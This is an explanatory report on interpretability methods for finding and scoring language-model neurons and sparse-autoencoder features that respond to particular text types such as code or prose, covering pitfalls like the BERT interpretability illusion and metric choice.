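# Text-type-specific activation in language models: how to find units that respond differently to code, prose and other genres

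## Units, activations and text types

A language model is a neural network that uses the text so far to compute what is likely to come next. Each step of that computation produces thousands of intermediate numbers. Researchers in interpretability, the field that tries to explain what trained networks compute, often find that some of these numbers are high on one type of text and low on another. For example, a neuron may be active throughout Python code but almost never in a novel. Such a difference is called a text-type-specific activation. These differences are fairly easy to find but harder to explain. The network may have learned mechanisms that it uses only for code, or code may simply make heavier use of general mechanisms, such as one that matches opening brackets with closing ones.

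### Tokens, prediction and loss

A model takes in text as a sequence of tokens from a fixed vocabulary. A token can be a whole word, a piece of a word, a punctuation mark or a stretch of white space. The division can look arbitrary. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023), a study of single neurons in seven language models, gives the example of "Harvard", which is one token after a space but two, "Har" and "vard", without it.

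At each position the model assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary. The loss at that position is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, $-\ln p(x_{t+1} \mid x_1,\dots,x_t)$. The loss is close to zero if the model gave that token a probability near 1, and large if it confidently predicted a different token. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower the average loss over a very large body of text. To measure how much a unit matters, researchers remove it and see how much the average loss rises.

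Levels of loss do not compare well across text types. Code and prose differ in how predictable they are to begin with, and also in how many characters one token covers. Gao, Biderman and colleagues (2021), in *The Pile*, deal with token length by converting loss into bits per byte,

$$\text{BPB} = \frac{L_T}{L_B}\cdot\frac{\ell}{\ln 2},$$

where $\ell$ is the loss per token, $L_T$ the length of the text in tokens and $L_B$ its length in bytes. With the tokenizer of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, their corpus has about 0.293 tokens per byte, or 3.4 bytes per token. The conversion does nothing about predictability, so the rise in loss on code after a removal is a safer measure than the gap between the loss on code and the loss on prose.

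### The units

The models here are transformers, which keep one vector, called the residual stream, for each token position. A stack of attention and feed-forward layers reads from this vector and adds to it.

An attention layer consists of several heads. At each position, a head computes a weight for that position and every earlier one, then brings over a weighted mix of their information. Heads are the only parts that move information between positions, so researchers study them to learn how evidence about a text's type reaches the current token from what may be hundreds of tokens back. A head outputs a vector, so a researcher who wants a single activation must first reduce it to a number, such as its length.

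A feed-forward block works on each position separately. Its hidden layer consists of neurons, and the activation of neuron $i$ at token $t$ is

$$a_{t,i} = \sigma\big(w_i \cdot \gamma(h_t) + b_i\big).$$

Here $h_t$ is the residual stream at that token, $\gamma$ rescales it to a standard size, $w_i$ is the direction the neuron reads, $b_i$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function. Gurnee and colleagues studied models in which $\sigma$ is the GELU, a smooth curve that stays near zero for negative inputs and approaches the input for large positive ones. The neuron then adds $a_{t,i}$ times its output vector to the residual stream. Researchers study neurons because each has its own nonlinearity and because the feed-forward layers hold about two thirds of a model's parameters.

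In Pythia, the family of open models that Gurnee and colleagues used, the attention and feed-forward blocks in each layer run in parallel, so a neuron in the first layer depends only on the current token. If such a neuron is more active on code than on prose, the difference must come entirely from the tokens each contains.

A sparse-autoencoder feature is not a part of the model at all. Researchers train a second network, the sparse autoencoder, to rebuild the model's activations at one layer from a small number of active directions. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, describe an encoding step and a decoding step. Written out feature by feature, they are

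$$z_j = \sigma(e_j \cdot x + c_j), \qquad \hat{x} = d_0 + \sum_j z_j\, d_j.$$

The vector $x$ holds the model's activations at one token, $\hat{x}$ is its reconstruction, and $z_j$ is the activation of feature $j$. There are more features than entries in $x$, and most $z_j$ are zero at any given token. The vector $e_j$ determines when feature $j$ is active, $d_j$ is the direction the feature contributes to $\hat{x}$, and $c_j$ and $d_0$ are constants. Researchers study these features because they hope the features separate what single neurons mix together.

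Experts occur only in mixture-of-experts models. They are parallel feed-forward blocks that replace the single block in an ordinary transformer layer, and a small router selects a few of them for each token. Researchers study experts because the router's selections are explicit, so anyone with access to the model can count how often each expert handles code.

### Superposition, and why a single neuron might mean anything

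A model has to represent far more properties of text than it has neurons. Gurnee and colleagues point to personal names alone: GPT-3 probably stores something about more people than its five million or so neurons could cover one by one. Superposition is the arrangement in which a layer of $d$ dimensions represents more than $d$ properties, each as its own direction. So many directions cannot all be at right angles, and the properties interfere with one another. In a layer of neurons, superposition makes some neurons polysemantic, that is, responsive to several unrelated properties. (Much of the literature, Gurnee and colleagues included, uses "feature" for a property of the input as well as for a unit of a sparse autoencoder.)

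"Finding Neurons in a Haystack" (Gurnee et al., 2023) examined 21 compound words, such as "social security" and "prime factors". It searched for neurons that were active on the pair but inactive when either word appeared next to something else, and found many that made the distinction almost perfectly. On a much wider sample of text, the same neurons were also active on many unrelated word sequences. No single neuron responded only to "social security", but the summed activation of three neurons in one layer separated the phrase almost perfectly from everything else in the sample.

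Whether a neuron counts as polysemantic depends partly on which inputs one considers related. A neuron active on knives, forks and spoons has an obvious common theme. One that is active on Python, Java and Go might be responding to code, or to three separate things that happen to look alike to a programmer. Gurnee and colleagues concede that "shared meaning" has no formal definition yet.

Text types make superposition unusually easy, because two properties that never occur together can share a neuron with little interference. Gurnee and colleagues imagine a model with 100 neurons, each of which represents one property of Python code and one property of romance novels. Other information in the residual stream indicates the text type, and later layers can use it to determine which property the neuron represents. A researcher who compared such a neuron's average activation on Python and on romance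 novels might find no difference, even though the neuron represents a different property in each.

Researchers study single neurons rather than arbitrary directions because of the nonlinearity in the hidden layer. A single coordinate of the residual stream has no special standing, because if we rotate every vector in the stream and rotate the weights that read from it and write to it to match, the model computes the same function (normalisation aside). In the hidden layer, however, the nonlinearity $\sigma$ acts on one coordinate at a time, and $\sigma(Ra)$ generally differs from $R\,\sigma(a)$ for a rotation $R$, so the rotation changes what the model computes. This makes the neurons' axes a "privileged basis" and gives some reason to expect training to align useful properties with them.

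Gurnee and colleagues tested this on the compound words. They trained classifiers that each used a single neuron and kept the best 50 in a layer. They then did the same with scrambled coordinates, which they made by multiplying the activations by a random matrix. Across five such matrices, the real neurons predicted the compound words better. This supports looking at neurons in general, but it does not show that any particular neuron has one meaning. The test also covered only word pairs, which are much narrower than text types.

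### Genre, register, topic, domain

Linguists have several words for kinds of text and do not agree on how to use them. Lee (2001) tried to clarify the terms in *Genres, Registers, Text Types, Domains, and Styles*. In his account, a genre is a category that a culture recognises, such as the sermon, the recipe or the will, and membership depends on audience, purpose and occasion rather than wording. A register is language seen as fitted to a situation, so wills, affidavits and courtroom debates can share one legal register. Style belongs to an individual writer or text. A text type, in the linguist Douglas Biber's strict sense, is a group of texts classified by their grammar and vocabulary alone. A biography and a novel may belong to the same text type because both are third-person narratives in the past tense.

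"Domain" has the least settled meaning of these words. In the British National Corpus, a collection of written and spoken English, it means a broad subject field. In machine translation it mostly means where a text came from. *What's in a Domain?* (van der Wees, Bisazza and colleagues, 2015) criticizes this usage and separates topic, the general subject of a document, from genre. Its test set pairs Arabic news articles with readers' comments on the same articles, so that both genres cover the same topics. A translation system trained on data balanced between the genres scored 19.9 on news and 16.0 on comments in BLEU, a measure of overlap with a human translation. The average difference between topics was only 0.6. The sizes of these differences are specific to an older kind of translation system. But most collections of text differ from one another in both topic and genre, so a unit that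 tells two of them apart could be responding to either.

A programming language is distinct from a text type. Python and Go differ in vocabulary and grammar, much as French and English do, and a programmer can write a test, a web server or a configuration script in either.

Lee notes that most linguists perhaps use "text type" and "genre" interchangeably, and he accepts looser usage if writers make clear what they mean. Researchers who study language models need a loose term because they work with categories as different as Python code, patents and fiction. This report uses "text type" for any labelled category of text, whatever the label is based on.

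### Where the labels come from

Most often the label rests on where the text was found. The Pile, which Gao and colleagues at the research group EleutherAI assembled to train language models, is 825 GiB of text in 22 subsets, and the Pythia models learned from it. Its subsets are a convenient set of ready-made text types. Some of the most useful are these, with each subset's share of the bytes in the training mixture:

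| Subset | Contents | Share | Mean document size |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | open-source code repositories | 7.59% | 5.25 KiB |
| ArXiv | research papers, written in LaTeX | 8.96% | 46.61 KiB |
| USPTO Backgrounds | background sections of US patents | 3.65% | 4.08 KiB |
| FreeLaw | opinions of US federal and state courts | 6.12% | 15.06 KiB |
| Stack Exchange | questions and answers | 5.13% | 2.16 KiB |
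| Books3 | fiction and non-fiction books | 12.07% | 538.36 KiB |
| Pile-CC | general web pages | 18.11% | 4.33 KiB |
| EuroParl | European Parliament proceedings in 21 languages | 0.73% | 68.87 KiB |

The labels record each text's source, which only sometimes matches a genre. Court opinions are clearly a genre, but Books3 contains both novels and non-fiction, and Stack Exchange covers topics from programming to Buddhism. ArXiv papers are academic prose full of typesetting commands, so a unit that is active on backslashes will look like a unit for academic writing. GitHub files contain comments in ordinary English. The average book in Books3 is also about a hundred times as long as the average GitHub document, so a unit that is active near the start of documents would have a higher average activation on code for that reason alone. No one has checked the labels text by text. Biderman, Bicheno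 and Gao (2022) write in *Datasheet for the Pile* that it is impractical, at this scale, to verify that every text is what it purports to be.

Researchers can get labels closer to what a linguist would want, though with trade-offs. Lee assigned each of the 4,124 texts in the British National Corpus one of 70 genre labels by himself, which makes for consistency, but he admits that some of his decisions are open to debate. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) sorted a 200-billion-token collection of web pages by 24 topics and, independently, by 24 formats, where format covers style, intent and venue. A large language model labelled a sample, and small classifiers learned to copy its labels. The normalised mutual information between topic and format was about 0.10, on a scale from 0 (independent) to 1 (each determines the other). With labels like these, researchers can vary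 the format while holding the topic roughly constant.

Automatic clustering is a poor substitute for labelling. When Wettig and colleagues had an algorithm group the same pages by similarity, the groups followed topic (0.46 on the same scale) far more than format (0.13). Their own labels also have limits, because a model assigned them and the categories are broad. Cooking recipes count as tutorials, for example, and mathematics falls under science and technology.

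### Three strengths of claim

Suppose a researcher has a unit, a labelled corpus and a clear difference in activation. There are three things the researcher might go on to assert, each stronger than the one before:

1. The unit responds more to one text type than to others. Recorded activations are enough to show this.
2. The model needs the unit for that text type. Here the researcher has to remove the unit and find that the loss on that text type rises.
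3. The unit belongs to a mechanism that serves only that text type. For this, the removal must leave other text types unharmed, and the parts of the model that drive the unit and make use of its output must be just as restricted.

A unit that responds to a text type is not necessarily needed to predict it. Liu and Deng distinguish when a feature activates from what it does. In two open models, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, they took features whose weights pointed to a coherent group of output tokens and paired each with a feature of matched size, active at the same position, whose weights did not. Setting the first feature to zero changed a next-token score more than setting the second to zero in 88 to 100 percent of pairs, depending on the layer. Two features active at the same position can therefore differ greatly in their effect on a given prediction.

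A hypothetical neuron shows how much the three claims can differ. It outputs 2 on every opening parenthesis and 0 on every other token, in any text. If opening parentheses make up 5 percent of the tokens in a code sample and 0.5 percent in a prose sample, the neuron's mean activation is 0.10 on code and 0.01 on prose. Given this tenfold difference, it is correct to report that the neuron responds more to code.

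The model may not need a neuron that responds to parentheses. If another neuron does the same job, removing this one could leave the loss on code unchanged. Suppose instead that no other neuron can replace it, and that removing it adds 0.2 to the loss at each parenthesis. The average loss per token then rises by 0.010 on code and 0.001 on prose, because parentheses are ten times as common in code. The model does need the neuron for code, and a chart of the increases by text type would show a much taller bar for code. But the neuron is not specific to code, since it does the same job in prose and removing it adds the same loss per parenthesis.

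This is a pure composition effect, meaning the neuron's activation differs between the text types only because they contain different tokens. Comparing its activation on parentheses in code and in prose would show this, because the activation is 2 in both. If it were 2 in code and 0 in prose, the difference would be a within-token effect, which the number of parentheses in each text type could not explain.

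## Evidence from the passages that activate a unit most

The oldest way to find out what a unit responds to is to read the text on which it is most active. A researcher runs a corpus through the model, records the unit's activation at every token, and scores each passage by its highest activation. The researcher then reads the ten or twenty highest-scoring passages and looks for something they have in common. If all of them are Python code, the unit appears to respond to Python.

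The mix of texts in the corpus affects which passages activate a unit most. A unit that responded in the same way to every text type would have one or two GitHub passages in its top twenty if the corpus were the Pile, and about ten code passages if the corpus were half code.

A list can consist entirely of code even when the neuron is, on average, just as active on prose. Suppose a neuron's activation averages 1 on both code and prose, but reaches 5 on code and never exceeds 4 on prose. If the corpus holds twenty passages of code that take the neuron above 4, they will fill a list of the top twenty. Real neurons can behave somewhat like this. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) compared the activations of single neurons on texts about different subjects, such as business and technology, and found that each subject tended to occupy its own part of a neuron's range. When the researchers read examples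 from the bottom, middle and top of the range for selected neurons, the content changed from one part to the next.

### Recurrent networks trained on Tolstoy and on Linux

*Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks* (Karpathy, Johnson and Li, 2015) gives an early set of examples from LSTMs that read text one character at a time and carry a memory forward. The memory consists of cells, each holding a number that the network can keep, change or reset at every step. Some networks learned from *War and Peace* (about 3.3 million characters) and others from the source code of the Linux kernel (about 6.2 million).

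Karpathy and colleagues coloured each character of a text by the value of one cell. One cell started high on each new line and decayed until the line ended, so it worked as a counter of line length. Others switched on inside quotation marks, inside comments, or in the parentheses after an "if", and one grew stronger as code became more deeply indented. A quotation cell tracked a quotation for about 230 characters, although training could directly capture dependencies of at most 100 characters. Unlike a list of top passages, this display covers continuous text, so the reader also sees where the cell is off.

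It doesn't compare code with prose, however, because no network learned from both. The indentation cell has no counterpart in the Tolstoy network, so we cannot see how the same unit responds to a novel. Every cell in the Linux network is a cell for code in the trivial sense that the network learned from nothing else. Running Tolstoy through the Linux network would not help much, since any change in a cell's activation might come from the unfamiliarity of the input, so comparing text types requires one model that has learned from all of them.

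### The BERT illusion

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied BERT on several kinds of text in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. BERT is a Google model that reads a whole sentence at once and puts a special marker at its start. Researchers commonly use the final layer's vector at that marker, a list of 768 numbers, as a summary of the sentence. Bolukbasi and colleagues call each of the 768 coordinates a neuron, although none of them belongs to the hidden layer of a feed-forward block.

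The researchers computed this vector for 624,712 sentences from four corpora: questions from the website Quora, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels. They sorted each corpus separately. For coordinate 221, the top Quora sentences were questions about the meaning of songs. In the question-answering passages, the top sentences began with a date and reported an event, such as an air battle in 1940 or a football club's talks about a stadium. The top sentences from the novels described a character taking something out of a pocket or briefcase. A researcher who used only one of these corpora would have found a simple interpretation of the coordinate and had no reason to doubt it.

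To find out how common this was, the researchers showed annotators sets of ten sentences and asked whether at least three of the sentences shared a pattern. Some sets held the ten sentences with the highest values on one coordinate. Others held the ten whose vectors had the highest dot products with a randomly chosen vector, or random direction. The rest held ten sentences drawn at random. Two annotators judged each set, knowing which corpus it came from but not whether it was a top-ten list or a random draw.

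| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Only one did | Neither did | Sentences per pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate ("neuron") | 25 | 20 (80%) | 2 (8%) | 3 (12%) | 6.80 |
| Random direction | 33 | 27 (82%) | 6 (18%) | 0 | 6.89 |
| Random sentences | 29 | 4 (14%) | 11 (38%) | 14 (48%) | 5.05 |

The annotators agreed on a pattern far less often for random sentences, so they did not simply imagine the patterns in the top ten. But random directions yielded patterns as readily as the model's own coordinates did, so a clear pattern in the top ten sentences is no evidence that a coordinate is a meaningful unit. The patterns also changed from corpus to corpus, with an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per coordinate across the four corpora.

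These samples are small. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, notes that the paper gives no confidence intervals. Wilson's standard formula for proportions gives 95 percent intervals of roughly 61 to 91 percent for coordinates and 66 to 91 percent for random directions, so the paper could have missed a moderate difference between the two. The interval for random sentences, 6 to 31 percent, is well below both. The kind of text may also matter. Annotators agreed on a pattern for all 14 coordinates they judged on the two Wikipedia collections, but for only 3 of 6 on the novels.

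There is also a reason to be careful about carrying the result over to feed-forward neurons. The coordinates of BERT's final vector, unlike neurons in a hidden layer, are not a privileged basis, so there was little reason to expect them to beat random directions in the first place. Bolukbasi and colleagues looked informally at two earlier layers and believed that the illusion occurred there as well, but they did not run the full comparison on hidden-layer neurons. (Other random baselines come up later.)

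### Why almost any direction looks meaningful

Part of the explanation is that each corpus occupies its own region of BERT's space. A linear classifier could identify which of the four corpora a sentence came from with high accuracy, using only the sentence's vector. The sentences furthest along a given direction therefore lie in a different region for each corpus and need not be alike.

Pooling corpora can make a coordinate look specific to one text type even if it also follows a consistent pattern in another. Bolukbasi and colleagues compared the ranges of the ten highest activations for each coordinate and each pair of corpora, and the ranges overlapped in 38 percent of cases. In the other 62 percent, all ten top sentences from one corpus must have outranked everything in the other, so a single top-ten list from the two corpora together would have contained sentences from only one of them.

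The paper attributes the pattern to the similarity of neighbouring sentences in BERT's representation space. The ten sentences furthest in a given direction often lie close together at the edge of the data, so they share a topic or form whether or not the direction itself represents anything.

To test this, the researchers took the sentences in each top ten and compared the distribution of their similarities to one another with the distribution of their similarities to their nearest neighbours in the full space. An overlap of 1 would mean the distributions were identical. The overlap averaged 0.026 for directions where annotators had found a pattern and 0.010 for directions where they had not. The difference is statistically clear ($p = 0.0004$), but both numbers are close to zero. The test is decent evidence that local resemblance contributes to the illusion, but weaker evidence for the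 paper's conclusion that the patterns arise primarily from it.

Unusual sentences were another possible cause of the illusion. In the Quora corpus, the 1 percent of sentences furthest from the others filled 48 percent of all top-ten places, and one question about a Dr. Dre lyric, full of nested quotation marks, was in the top ten for 56 coordinates. But the illusion persisted when the researchers left out the most distant 1 percent, or even 10 percent, of sentences. Part of the illusion came from the annotators, who differed in how readily they saw patterns, with one reporting 0.56 patterns per set and another 1.6.

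Some of BERT's directions do carry a meaning that survives a change of text type. Bolukbasi and colleagues also divided the sentences into five bands by activation and checked whether the frequency of a word rose or fell steadily from band to band. Within any single corpus, this happened for 23 to 30 percent of the pairs of coordinate and word, compared with 1.7 percent expected by chance. It happened in all four corpora for 1.9 percent of pairs, far more than chance would produce. Such directions are hard to identify from the ten sentences that activate them most, because a sentence has many properties and those ten may have something else in common.

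### A neuron whose top examples changed with more text

A unit's top examples can change even when the new text is of the same kind. Gurnee and colleagues describe a neuron they label 70M.L1.N111, which is neuron 111 in layer 1 of the Pythia model with 70 million parameters. It is a true feed-forward neuron, and one of the polysemantic neurons from their work on compound words. In 300 million tokens from the Pile's test set, its triggers included "prime factors" and "International Coven". When they used 10 billion tokens from the training set instead, the neuron was active on the letters "he" in German words that begin with "Schönhe" in 16 of the top 20 examples.

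Sixteen occurrences in 10 billion tokens is about one in 600 million, so a sample of 300 million tokens would more likely than not contain none at that level. Neither list describes the neuron well, because the first leaves out its strongest trigger and the second, read alone, would suggest that the neuron responds only to a handful of German words.

### Automated explanations

Nobody can read the top passages of millions of units, so researchers now have language models do it. According to *Circuit Insights* (2025), most of this work builds on a pipeline that Bills and colleagues published in 2023. They had GPT-4 read the passages that most activated a neuron in GPT-2, write a description, and then use that description to predict the neuron's activations. They scored the description by how closely the predictions matched the real activations.

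The scores improve on a reader's impression, but they depend on which passages are tested. A common design compares top-activating passages with random ones on which the unit is inactive. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025), which used 150 of each, acknowledges that this favours recall over precision, because a random sample rarely contains text that resembles the top passages without activating the unit. This is a serious weakness when studying text types. If a unit responds only to one programming language and the random passages are mostly prose, the description "computer code" will score very well even though it is too broad.

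*SAEExplainer* (2026) gives an example of this kind. Neuronpedia, a public directory of sparse-autoencoder features, described one feature as responding to instructions for web development. Texts written to fit that description did not activate the feature at all, but texts about the programming language Dart that included names from its libraries activated it strongly. The example is one of two case studies that the paper presents in support of its own method, so it does not show how often published labels fail.

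*How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) tested labels from the same directory on Gemma-3-27B, an open Google model. Karne selected features that were active on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, and checked whether they were also active on other versions of the sentence. In a late layer, the features were inactive on a reworded English version 7.3 percent of the time and on the Serbian versions 30.1 percent of the time. Selecting on English and Russian inflates that gap, but it cannot explain why the features were inactive more often on Serbian in Cyrillic script (34.6 percent) than on the identical sentences in Latin script (25.6 percent). In a manual check, the labels were largely accurate for the top examples they were based on. Karne varied language and script, and the equivalent experiment with genres remains to be done.

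Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) came closest to rerunning the BERT study in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*. They explained the same sparse-autoencoder features four times, once each from the top ten sequences in the Pile, C4 (a collection of web text), Wikipedia and GitHub code. To see whether features that scored well on one corpus also scored well on another, they computed the share of the variation in scores that comes from stable differences between features. This share would be 1 if every feature kept its score across corpora. For the test in which a model predicts activations token by token, it was 0.03 in Pythia-160M and 0.16 in Apertus-8B, a larger open model.

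Some of that instability may be real specialisation, since a feature for code ought to score differently on Wikipedia. But the Pile and C4 are both broad collections dominated by prose, and their lists of the ten best-explained features overlapped less than chance would predict. Scores were just as unstable when van der Ben and colleagues kept to a single corpus and drew a different ten sequences from a feature's top hundred. The wording of the explanations hardly changed, according to two automatic measures of similarity. In the BERT result, by contrast, the apparent meaning changed with the corpus. The study shows that the scores are unreliable, but less clearly that the descriptions are.

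Sparse-autoencoder features may also be less prone to the problem than neurons. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026, first published in 2024) reports a manual inspection of 50 random neurons and 50 random features from Claude 3 Sonnet. The neurons typically activated in several unrelated contexts, and the features were much easier to interpret. Automated scores for 100 neurons and 100 features also favored the features. A feature with a single meaning would have similar top examples in every corpus that contained it, but this comparison did not test that across different corpora.

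Researchers have improved their methods in response to some of these criticisms. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the explaining model up to ten of the examples that activate a feature most, and five more from each quarter of the feature's range of nonzero activations. It tests the explanation on separate articles and includes harder negatives, which are passages where a similar feature is active but the one being explained is not. But the examples and the test passages all come from articles, so the method could still miss a feature's response to source code.

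### Hypotheses, and the problem of silence

Top passages remain a good source of hypotheses. Few people would have thought to look for a cell that counts characters to the end of a line. The passages can also easily refute a hypothesis if the researcher lists them separately for each text type, as Bolukbasi and colleagues in effect did. If a supposed code neuron is strongly active on cookery, the label is wrong or at least incomplete. Gurnee and colleagues recommend a similar check for a neuron that seems to respond to French, which is to read its top examples from parts of the corpus where one would not expect much French.

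The lists cannot establish that a unit is inactive on other text types, which is half of any claim to specificity. A pooled list contains no information about the passages below the cutoff. A separate list for prose is better, because its top entry is the highest activation anywhere in the prose sample, but the sample is finite. In the study by van der Ben and colleagues, 258 of the Pythia features they sampled were active somewhere in their Pile text, and 35 of these were never active in 10,000 sequences of GitHub code (320,000 tokens). With no activation in $n$ independent tokens, the 95 percent upper limit on the true rate is about $3/n$, so such a feature could still be active on one code token in 107,000. Neighbouring tokens are not independent, so the real limit is higher.

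The passages also don't show what a unit contributes to the model's predictions. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) compared descriptions based on top passages with those based on the output tokens a feature promotes. For one feature in a Gemma model, the passages suggested political events and milestones, while the promoted tokens were about days, weeks and months. Both descriptions may be right, since political news is full of dates, but someone who saw only the passages could easily have classified the feature as political.

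## Scoring units on labelled collections of text

A list of top passages covers a tiny part of the corpus. If every document carries a label for its text type, a researcher can use all of the activations instead, and compute a score for how well each unit separates, say, code from prose. The procedure usually has six steps:

1. Sample documents of each text type and cut them to the same length.
2. Run them through the model and record the activation of every unit at every token.
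3. Aggregate over tokens, so that each unit has one number per document or per text type.
4. Compute a score from these numbers.
5. Rank the units by score and keep those at the top.
6. Compute the score again for those units, on documents that played no part in the ranking.

Gurnee and colleagues used 8,413 sequences from nine subsets of the Pile, each about 512 tokens long and starting at a random place in its document. They also took random stretches of European Parliament proceedings, partly because the opening of a document might hint at the speaker's country. For programming languages, they kept GitHub files that a language detector classified with more than 90 percent confidence, and ignored the first 50 tokens, which often contain a licence rather than code. The confidence filter makes the labels more reliable but removes the files that are hardest to classify, so scores on the rest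 are probably a little too high.

### Aggregating over tokens

Suppose a unit has activations $a_1,\dots,a_T$ on a document of $T$ tokens. Researchers commonly reduce these to their mean, their maximum, the value at the last token, or the share of tokens above zero:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t} a_t, \qquad \max_t a_t, \qquad a_T, \qquad \frac{1}{T}\sum_t \mathbf{1}[a_t > 0].$$

Mean activation suits a unit that is active throughout a document, but a few very high activations can also produce a moderate mean. Gurnee and colleagues point out that a neuron for French nouns and a neuron for French verbs would both have a high mean on French documents, so they also examined the selected neurons' activations at individual tokens.

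Taking a unit's maximum activation over each document picks up units that respond to something rare, such as a copyright notice. The maximum also tends to grow with the document's length. If a unit has a 0.1 percent chance of a high activation at each token, about 40 percent of 512-token documents and over 99 percent of 5,000-token documents will contain at least one.

Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, compared grammatical and ungrammatical sentences using only the last token. That is reasonable for their purpose, since the model has processed the whole sentence by then. It is riskier for text types, because an excerpt of code might end on a brace and an excerpt of prose on a full stop, and the unit might respond only to that difference.

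The share of tokens on which a neuron's activation is above zero doesn't measure how strong the activations are, so a neuron that reaches only 0.01 on every token of a novel counts as fully active on it. In LLaMA models, each entry of the hidden layer is a product, $\sigma(w_i \cdot x)\,(v_i \cdot x)$, where $x$ is the block's input vector. *Language-Specific Neurons* (Tang, Luo and colleagues, 2024) counts a neuron as active if the first factor is positive. But such a neuron adds almost nothing to the residual stream if the second factor is close to zero.

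### Differences in means and ranks

Let $P$ be the documents or tokens of one text type and $N$ all the others. The simplest score for unit $j$ is the difference between its mean activations,

$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{i \in P} a_{ij} - \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{i \in N} a_{ij}.$$

This depends on the unit's scale. A neuron with large activations everywhere can outrank one with small activations that separates the text types far better. Welch's t-statistic corrects for this by dividing the difference by its standard error,

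$$t_j = \frac{\Delta_j}{\sqrt{v_P/n_P + v_N/n_N}},$$

where $v_P$ and $v_N$ are the variances of the activations in the two groups and $n_P$ and $n_N$ the numbers of observations. Kryvosheieva and colleagues ranked coordinates of the residual stream by this statistic and kept the top 1 percent. They took the absolute value of each activation first, so a strongly negative activation counted the same as a strongly positive one.

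The area under the ROC curve (AUC) uses only the order of the activations. It is the probability that a random item from $P$ has a higher activation than a random item from $N$, with ties counting half:

$$\text{AUC} = \Pr(a_P > a_N) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(a_P = a_N).$$

A value of 0.5 means no separation and 1 means complete separation.

These scores can disagree badly. The table gives them for three hypothetical neurons on 1,000 tokens of code and 1,000 of prose. In the last three columns, explained below, an active neuron counts as a prediction that the token is code.

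| Neuron | On code | On prose | $\Delta$ | $t$ | AUC | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 on 90% of tokens | 1 on 2% | 0.88 | 84 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| B | 10 on 10% of tokens | never active | 1.00 | 10.5 | 0.55 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| C | 10 on 60% of tokens | 10 on 50% | 1.00 | 4.5 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.57 |

Neuron A is close to a context neuron for code, but it ranks last by mean difference. Neuron B activates only on code, but on few tokens, perhaps semicolons. Neuron C is nearly generic. Neither the mean difference nor the AUC separates B from C. B's AUC is low because its activation is zero on most code tokens and all prose tokens, so most comparisons are ties.

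The t-statistic ranks the three sensibly, but even C's value of 4.5 is far beyond what chance would produce. For a given difference, $t$ grows with the square root of the sample size, so with a million independent tokens of each type, a difference of one hundredth of a standard deviation gives a $t$ of about 7. The statistic is useful for ranking units on the same sample, but a large value does not mean a large difference.

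### One neuron as a classifier

Researchers in this field often train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a label from a model's activations. With a single neuron as its input, a linear probe amounts to a threshold on the activation. If TP is the number of code tokens that the probe labels as code, FP the number of other tokens it labels as code, and FN the number of code tokens it misses, then

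$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

Gurnee and colleagues use precision and recall as clues to what a neuron responds to. High recall with low precision suggests that the neuron responds to something broader than the label, or that it is polysemantic. In Pythia-6.9B, a neuron they found when probing for passive verbs was active on all passive verbs, but also on neighbouring prepositions and some past participles. Low recall with high precision suggests that the neuron responds to something narrower than the label. A neuron they found when probing for verbs was active on most verbs, especially infinitives, but not on passive verbs.

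F1 combines precision and recall and can hide which of them is low. In the table, the nearly generic neuron C has an F1 of 0.57, while neuron B, which is never active on prose, has only 0.18. A classifier that labelled every token as code would score higher than both, with a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67. If a share $\pi$ of the tokens is code, labelling everything as code gives an F1 of $2\pi/(1+\pi)$, and a neuron's F1 means little without comparison to that baseline.

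Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, asked which scores can tell a correct label from one that is too narrow or too broad. They give the example of a unit that is active on pictures of cats and dogs but not on pictures of other animals. Every picture that activates it shows an animal, so the label "animal" has perfect precision. The unit is active on every dog, so "dog" has perfect recall. Only "pet" has both. (Oikarinen and colleagues use the two words the other way round, because they treat the label as the prediction and the activation as the truth. Readers who compare papers need to check which convention each one follows.)

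They turned the example into two tests, one that deletes half of the correct labels at random and one that adds incorrect labels. A reliable score should fall in both. Of 18 scores, only five passed: F1, Pearson correlation, cosine similarity, the area under the precision-recall curve, and intersection over union, which is the number of items that are both active and labelled, divided by the number that are either. The AUC and the mean difference failed. If code is rare in the collection and half of the code documents lose their label at random, the average over those that keep it stays about the same. The rest join a much larger group of other documents and barely affect its average, so the score hardly changes.

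### Sparse probing

A text type might correspond to a few neurons rather than one. A $k$-sparse probe is a linear classifier that uses at most $k$ neurons of a layer,

$$\hat{y} = \mathbf{1}\Big[\, b + \sum_{j \in S} w_j a_j > 0 \Big], \qquad |S| \le k.$$

Fitting the weights is easy once the set $S$ is known, but choosing $S$ is hard. A layer of Pythia-6.9B has 16,384 neurons, so there are about 134 million ways to choose even a set of two. Gurnee and colleagues compared several ways to choose $S$. The quickest ranks neurons by mean difference and takes the top $k$. A slower one trains a probe on many neurons with a penalty on large weights, then keeps the neurons with the largest weights. The slowest is an optimisation method that can find a provably best set, although it often reached their one-minute time limit.

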